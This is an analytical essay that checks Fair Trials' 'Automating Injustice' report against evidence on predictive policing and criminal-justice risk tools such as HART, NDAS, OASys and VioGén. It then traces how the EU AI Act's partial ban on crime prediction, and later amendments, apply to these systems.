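HART sorts people into three groups by what it expects them to do in the next two years: high risk (a serious offence such as robbery or murder), moderate risk (only less serious offences) and low risk (no offence). Fair Trials writes that HART was right 62 percent of the time, "little better than a guess". That would be a fair comment about a coin toss, which has two outcomes, but HART chooses among three.

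Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) report in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that HART was right in 62.8 percent of nearly 15,000 custody cases from 2013, which its developers had not used to build it. Two of the paper's four authors were not neutral, because Geoffrey Barnes had helped to create HART and Sheena Urwin worked for Durham police. Of the people in those cases, about 12 percent had a serious offence recorded against them within two years, 48 percent had only less serious ones and 40 percent had none. These base rates can be used to calculate how often different kinds of guessing would have been right.

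| Method | Share of 2013 cases right |
|---|---|
| Choose one of the three groups at random | 33% |
| Choose at random, in proportion to the real outcomes | 41% |
| Call everyone moderate risk | 48% |
| HART | 63% |

HART did clearly better than guessing. Fair Trials also misreads a second figure when it says that HART's high-risk predictions were 52 percent accurate. Oswald and colleagues report that, of the people with a serious new offence, HART had rated 52.7 percent high risk. Of everyone HART rated high risk, only 34 percent went on to have a serious offence recorded, so about two-thirds were false positives. The 34 percent figure would have supported Fair Trials' case better than the one it used.

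A high rating was still informative, since 34 percent is almost three times the base rate of 12 percent. But it also excluded people from Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that spared participants prosecution and was open only to those rated moderate. Some of the false positives were deliberate. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* quotes Urwin as saying that "not all errors are equal". The developers most wanted to avoid rating someone low risk who then committed a serious offence. In the 2013 data this happened 108 times, while 332 people rated high risk had no new offence recorded.

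HART did less well in a later trial, which compared it with custody officers who assessed the same people in 2016 and 2017 (Thompson 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). HART was right 53.8 percent of the time and the officers 52.2 percent. If the outcomes were spread as in 2013, rating everyone moderate would have been right 48 percent of the time, so neither did much better. But HART's low ratings were clearly more accurate than the officers', at 78.8 percent against 66.5 percent. These results came out after *Automating Injustice*, but they support its doubts about HART better than the figures available when it was written.

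HART also used Mosaic, a marketing product that sorts British postcodes into types of household, made by the data company Experian. One type, "Crowded Kaleidoscope", described multicultural families in cramped flats and listed Abdi and Asha as typical names. Experian built the types partly from personal names linked to ethnicity. Mosaic was only one of HART's 34 inputs, 29 of which concerned criminal history, but it meant that a suspect's neighbours could affect whether police prosecuted.

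The developers thought the postcode data unlikely to be a proxy for race because County Durham is mostly white, though they admitted that they hadn't tested this. They also accepted that postcodes were related to deprivation. A fact can help to predict crime without causing it, so Fair Trials misses the point when it accuses them of confusing correlation with causation. The better objection is that prosecuting someone because of where they live is unfair, however well postcodes predict crime. Durham police removed Mosaic from HART after Big Brother Watch exposed its use. Fair Trials reports this in its case study, but its chapter on discrimination still describes HART as using Mosaic.

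The whole system was also out of use by September 2021, when Fair Trials described it as current. Thompson reports that Durham police stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and properly supervised. A later Fair Trials article, *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, gives the end date as 2021. Whichever date is right, the developers' earlier prediction that HART's use would "expand" no longer reflected the police's plans.

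The account of NDAS has a similar problem. One of its models was meant to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious gun or knife offence in the next two years. Fair Trials complains that its precision, the share of flagged people who go on to commit the predicted offence, was "just 54 per cent" in early tests. For such a rare crime, that would be very good. If one in 100 people on file committed such an offence, the people flagged would be 54 times as likely to do so as people picked at random.

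The 54 percent figure, which comes from a police briefing of November 2019, was too high. Wired UK reported in August 2020 that the developers had later found a coding error and that the model was much less accurate than they had thought. Fair Trials repeats the figure without mentioning the error. For the Sensing Project, it relies on Amnesty International's 2020 investigation, which can't establish that the pilot was still running a year later.

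### Secrecy, complexity and appeals

Fair Trials gives several reasons why people can't scrutinize these systems, and different reasons apply to different systems. One reason is that companies may refuse to disclose how their products work, and the clearest example is Delia, the Milan police's software. Fair Trials also lists HART, SKALA and the Sensing Project as involving proprietary software, but police forces built or helped to build all three. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for not explaining a system that the police own.

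Some models are hard to understand even without any secrecy. HART consists of 509 decision trees, each of which votes for a risk level, and the model outputs the level with the most votes. Oswald and colleagues count more than 4.2 million decision points in these trees. They write that Durham could publish them all, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort. Fair Trials also discusses neural networks, but none of its case studies identifies one. Ferris and Lyall found in 2025 that most of the systems European police and criminal justice authorities use still rely on classic statistics.

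Even a simple, public system can leave people with no good way to challenge it. The Top600's criteria were public, but that was little help to a man whose arrests had not led to convictions. In Roermond, a driver could hardly dispute a score he didn't know existed. Ferris and Lyall report that this kind of secrecy continues in the four countries they cover, and that there is no clear framework for holding anyone accountable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found more generally that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights.

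Lawyers told Fair Trials that OASys reports often repeat text from earlier assessments. In one case, staff mixed up two names and wrongly recorded that someone had a problem with domestic violence. That person needed to see the report and have it corrected before a court or parole board relied on it, because publishing the formula would not have exposed the mistake.

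## Why did the report call for a ban, and how much of it became law?

Before it called for a ban, Fair Trials asked mainly for regulation, in a policy paper that seems to date from 2020, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*. Under the paper's proposals, tools that inform custody decisions would have to favour release, and developers would have to test whether the tools reduced pre-trial detention. By September 2021 Fair Trials had concluded that "no number of safeguards, short of a full statutory prohibition" would protect people from systems that predict crime.

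### Why safeguards would not be enough

"Automating Injustice" mainly argues that these systems let the state punish people for things they haven't done. Police follow, stop, fine and arrest people because of a rating, and officials may threaten to take their children away, often without any charge. Some ratings depend on what a sibling or friend did. Fair Trials reports that outside ethics reviewers of NDAS, the West Midlands prediction project, also warned of a "reversal of the presumption of innocence on the basis of statistical prediction".

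This argument fits police lists better than prisons and courts. A court has already convicted most of the people RisCanvi rates, and a high rating can delay their release only within their sentence. A suspect whom HART rated high risk still faced an ordinary prosecution and trial. Both outcomes may be unfair, but neither is punishment without trial. The Top400 is a much better example, because a boy could get two years of police attention without any conviction.

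Fair Trials writes that the systems can clearly infringe the presumption of innocence "from a moral and ethical viewpoint", but concedes that it is unclear whether they violate it legally. The EU directive on the presumption protects suspects and accused persons in criminal proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights has generally held that the presumption does not cover what police do before a charge, and that preventive measures such as surveillance are not criminal sanctions. However, some of its judgments treat the presumption as a broader principle.

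In the opening summary of *Automating Injustice*, Fair Trials makes the much bolder claim that "the very purpose of these systems is to undermine" the right, although it later accepts that they have the legitimate aim of preventing crime. The moral claim doesn't depend on a court's approval, but it does have to be weighed against other moral claims, such as those of likely victims.

Fair Trials also argues that statistics about groups cannot establish what one person will do. This is true, but how much it matters depends on what police do with the rating. About a third of the people HART rated high risk went on to have a serious offence recorded, and the rating couldn't identify which third. Offering all of them drug treatment would do little harm to the other two-thirds, but prosecuting them all because of the rating would punish those two-thirds for serious offences that never happened.

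The usual safeguard is to have a person check the result. Fair Trials warns that this review can become a rubber stamp because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. It cites research showing that people give automated assessments more weight than other advice. Lawyers in England and Wales described a similar problem with OASys. When it rated someone high risk, probation staff added no comment, but when it rated someone low risk, they often listed concerns it had missed. If that is typical, human reviewers correct ratings that are too low but not ratings that are too high.

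However, Fair Trials goes too far when it infers from the systems' bad results that human intervention cannot correct them. According to its own source on ProKid, police staff rejected more than a third of the coloured reports. Those staff had the specific job of checking each report against the underlying records. A prison committee has no such simple way to check whether a risk rating is wrong.

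Fair Trials' last argument for a ban concerns a gap in EU data protection law. Both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the separate directive for police restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer makes the final decision, the restriction may not apply, even if the officer nearly always follows the computer. Governments can also pass laws authorising fully automated decisions, provided those laws include safeguards such as a right to human intervention. Fair Trials notes that European data protection authorities want human oversight to be "meaningful", but this is only a recommendation.

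The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023. It ruled in the SCHUFA case, about German credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. The ruling interpreted the GDPR, so its effect on police systems is less certain.

### What Fair Trials wanted to ban

The ban would stop police, courts and other criminal justice authorities from using AI or ADM systems "to predict, profile or assess people's risk or likelihood of 'criminal' behaviour". For all other systems, Fair Trials asks for these safeguards:

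- independent bias tests before and after a system comes into use, with criminal justice data separated by race, ethnicity and nationality;
- open-source processes, with no protection for trade secrets, and outputs that the public can understand;
- notice to anyone whose case a system may have affected;
- written reasons from the human decision-maker, including how the system influenced the decision;
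- a clear way to challenge the decision or the system.

As the first safeguard, Fair Trials wants the law to bar any system that its users cannot prove to be non-discriminatory. Most European countries lack the ethnicity data that such tests need, so this safeguard would work much like a second ban until governments collected the data.

The wording on "people's risk" also leaves it unclear whether the ban covers crime maps. The Dutch system CAS rates squares on a map, not people, so the ban, read literally, might not apply to it. The safeguards might not apply either, because they cover only systems that do not predict, profile or assess risk, and CAS predicts crime. Fair Trials probably meant to ban CAS, since it condemns the system elsewhere for treating poor areas as criminal, and the heading above the ban refers to predictive systems in general. But a legislator who copied the text would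 have to add that the ban includes crime maps.

The Top600 is also hard to fit under the ban Fair Trials proposed, because it made no forecast about anyone and a city ran it together with the police. A court might decide that the ban did not cover the Top600, even though the report gives it more space than any other system.

### Would people do any better?

If the tools were banned, judges deciding on bail or a sentence would still predict whether the defendant might reoffend, and police officers would still decide whom to watch. Fair Trials itself cites good evidence that people do this unfairly. In Dutch research, human judges gave first-generation Antilleans sentences 8 percent longer than other people, and Turkish people 11 percent longer. Judges in Belgium were more likely to convict people with names perceived as Muslim.

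Fair Trials replies that software trained on such decisions repeats them, makes them look neutral and makes them harder to contest. Developers can remove suspect inputs, but Fair Trials says that removing too many may make a system useless. The organisation wants people to decide high-impact cases on their particular facts and give written reasons.

The evidence does not settle whether software or people judge risk better. HART did about as well overall as Durham's custody officers, and the models in the SAVRY study were more accurate than the professionals but less fair to foreigners. Software is much easier to check than a judge, because researchers can run it on thousands of old cases and measure its errors. But this helps little if the police keep the software secret or nobody has the data to test it.

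A different objection to the ban is that Durham police used HART to decide who could avoid prosecution. Fair Trials calls the aims of the rehabilitation programme, Checkpoint, "extremely positive" but the use of predictions to select people for it unacceptable. This is a reasonable reply, since a police force can run such a programme without a forecast, for example by admitting everyone arrested for certain offences. Another solution would be to change the tool's design. HART's designers deliberately preferred to overestimate risk, whereas Fair Trials' earlier policy paper called for tools to favour the defendant. A version of HART that did so would have met that standard, but the ban proposed in 2021 would still forbid it.

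### VioGén, the hard case

Some tools exist mainly to protect victims. Spain's VioGén, launched in 2007, helps police decide how much protection someone needs after reporting violence by a partner or former partner. It is the best test of the proposed ban, although *Automating Injustice* doesn't mention it.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025), part of an Oxford University guide to AI in criminal justice, explains how the scoring worked as of August 2025:

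1. When a woman first reports violence, an officer fills in a form with 39 indicators. They cover the violence itself, the aggressor, the woman's circumstances and her own view of the danger. For example, the form asks about weapons, threats, jealousy, the man's police record, pregnancy and whether the violence has got worse in the past six months.
2. Each indicator has a weight based on studies of past cases. The program adds up the weights of those that apply and rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme.
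3. The officer can raise the rating.
4. Police later reassess the case with a second form of 43 indicators. This one also records improvements, such as the man keeping his distance, and new dangers, such as a broken restraining order.

The designers set the weights to miss as few dangerous men as possible, which means accepting more false alarms. This makes sense if a false alarm leads to extra patrols and a miss leads to a murder. But some of the indicators, including the man's mental health, addictions and family history of violence, would worry Fair Trials in any other system.

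Outsiders can't check how well VioGén works. The Spanish authorities haven't disclosed the algorithm's weights. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that it couldn't get any data beyond what the system's own experts had published, and that women's groups had no access either. In January 2025 the interior ministry launched VioGén 2, with revised forms and a recalibrated algorithm that it said would make fewer errors. By August 2025 the ministry had released no further technical details, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

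A similar tool in the Basque Country scores 20 items for a total of 0 to 48 points, and 24 or more means high risk. In the original study of 450 police files, it identified only 48 percent of the severe cases. An officer who took a lower rating as reassurance would have been wrong about more than half of the most dangerous men. A study in Mexico found that the tool identified 70 percent of severe cases.

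Fair Trials' wording would forbid VioGén, since police use it to assess a man's risk of committing a crime and the wording has no exception for protecting victims. Police could still protect women who report violence, but officers would have to judge the danger themselves or give everyone the same protection. Their judgments would depend on each officer's skill, while giving everyone the same protection would spread limited patrols over many more cases.

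An exception to the ban for tools that protect people would allow VioGén, but it could also allow ProKid, which the police used to refer children to youth care. Fair Trials argues that sensitive, individual decisions serve children better than police data. That argument would be harder to make against VioGén, because the person who reports the violence has asked for protection and an officer interviews her. A narrow exception might therefore cover only cases where a victim has reported a crime and the rating affects only her protection. Even this would be difficult to apply, since a restraining order protects one person by restricting another.

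### From the proposal to a partial ban

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 left predictive policing legal. In October 2021, a month after Fair Trials published its report, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution opposing police predictions about individuals, but its civil liberties committee had approved the text in June, before the report came out. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a ban on predictions based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. It then had to negotiate with national governments, and the law adopted in 2024 was narrower. Fair Trials says in *Artificial intelligence (AI), data and criminal justice* that it campaigned for the ban with partners across Europe. It calls the result a "partial ban" with "significant exemptions", and does not claim to have caused it.

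Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

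In the AI Act, "solely" refers to what a prediction is based on, whereas in data protection law it refers to whether a human took part in the decision. A police force therefore can't avoid the ban just by having an officer approve each rating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, add that any further elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

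The exemptions are still wide. One system the European Commission gives as an example of what is permitted helps judges decide whether to detain someone before trial. It is trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, and on their age group, social behaviour, income and employment. Fair Trials would ban this system, and says that data such as income makes these tools discriminate against poor people.

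### How the two bans would apply

The Act does not apply to the four British and Ukrainian systems among the thirteen. It is also uncertain whether the other nine count as AI under the Act, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission has not ruled on any of these systems, so the verdicts below are interpretations of the two texts.

| System | Fair Trials' proposed ban | AI Act ban |
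|---|---|---|
| Top600 | Unclear | Probably not |
| ProKid | Yes | Probably, if it counts as AI |
| CAS | Unclear | No |
| Delia | Probably | Probably not |
| RisCanvi | Yes, for violence | Probably not |
| VioGén | Yes | Probably not |

The Top600's criteria were simple rules, so it was probably not AI, and they concerned alleged crimes instead of personality.

ProKid comes closest to what the Act forbids. The European Commission gives an example of a police tool it considers likely to be illegal, which assesses the risk of children's "future violent and property offending", raises a child's rating because of a sibling or friend, and leads to referrals to youth "care" services. Fair Trials' description of ProKid has the same phrase about offending and nearly the same wording about a sibling or friend, so the Commission may well have used *Automating Injustice* or a text based on it, though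 it names neither the report nor the tool. ProKid itself also used a child's own police record, which its defenders could call objective facts, and the original version applied fixed rules.

CAS is the clearest example of the difference between the Act and what Fair Trials wanted. According to the European Commission, the ban does not cover place-based prediction unless someone uses an area's rating to help profile a person who lives there. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that systems outside the ban count as "high-risk" and have to meet other requirements. That is generally right for systems that rate individuals, but a map that profiles nobody may fall outside those requirements too.

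Delia starts from real robberies and looks for whoever committed them, which resembles an ordinary investigation. It's unclear whether a forecast about an unidentified robber counts as a risk assessment of a person. Delia's use of ethnicity could still break the separate EU rule against discriminatory profiling by police.

RisCanvi resembles another of the European Commission's permitted examples, a tool that helps to decide on a prisoner's early release. The Commission permits such a tool if the profile merely supports a human assessment of past offences and of behaviour relevant to rehabilitation. RisCanvi's interviews and committee seem to meet this condition. But the exemption is harder to justify if the committee usually accepts the rating, or if the rating depends heavily on a parent's criminal record.

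VioGén probably falls outside the ban because each assessment begins with a reported crime and involves an officer. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss VioGén.

The Act also excludes systems used only for national security. This exclusion could apply to tools like RADAR-iTE, which rates suspected Islamist extremists. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission has not explained where law enforcement ends and national security begins, though a system that serves both purposes must comply with the Act.

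### Enforcement and delay

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. By early 2026 no authority had announced action over any of the Act's prohibited practices, according to a Future of Privacy Forum post.

The Dutch justice ministry has meanwhile told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, a tool the service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. An investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers.

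Systems that rate individuals but fall outside the ban will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The people who oversee them must have the training and authority to question the output, and must understand automation bias. Fair Trials considers this kind of safeguard inadequate. It has not yet taken effect, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. They were due to apply to police and prison systems from 2 August 2026, and the Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest new date. The preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

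The 2026 amendments added two bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but left Article 5(1)(d) unchanged. Fair Trials continues to call for an outright ban on predictive systems in criminal justice. The amendments moved towards one of its smaller demands by letting more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. A police force that uses someone else's system may now use such data to test for bias under strict conditions, but the new rule does not require it to.
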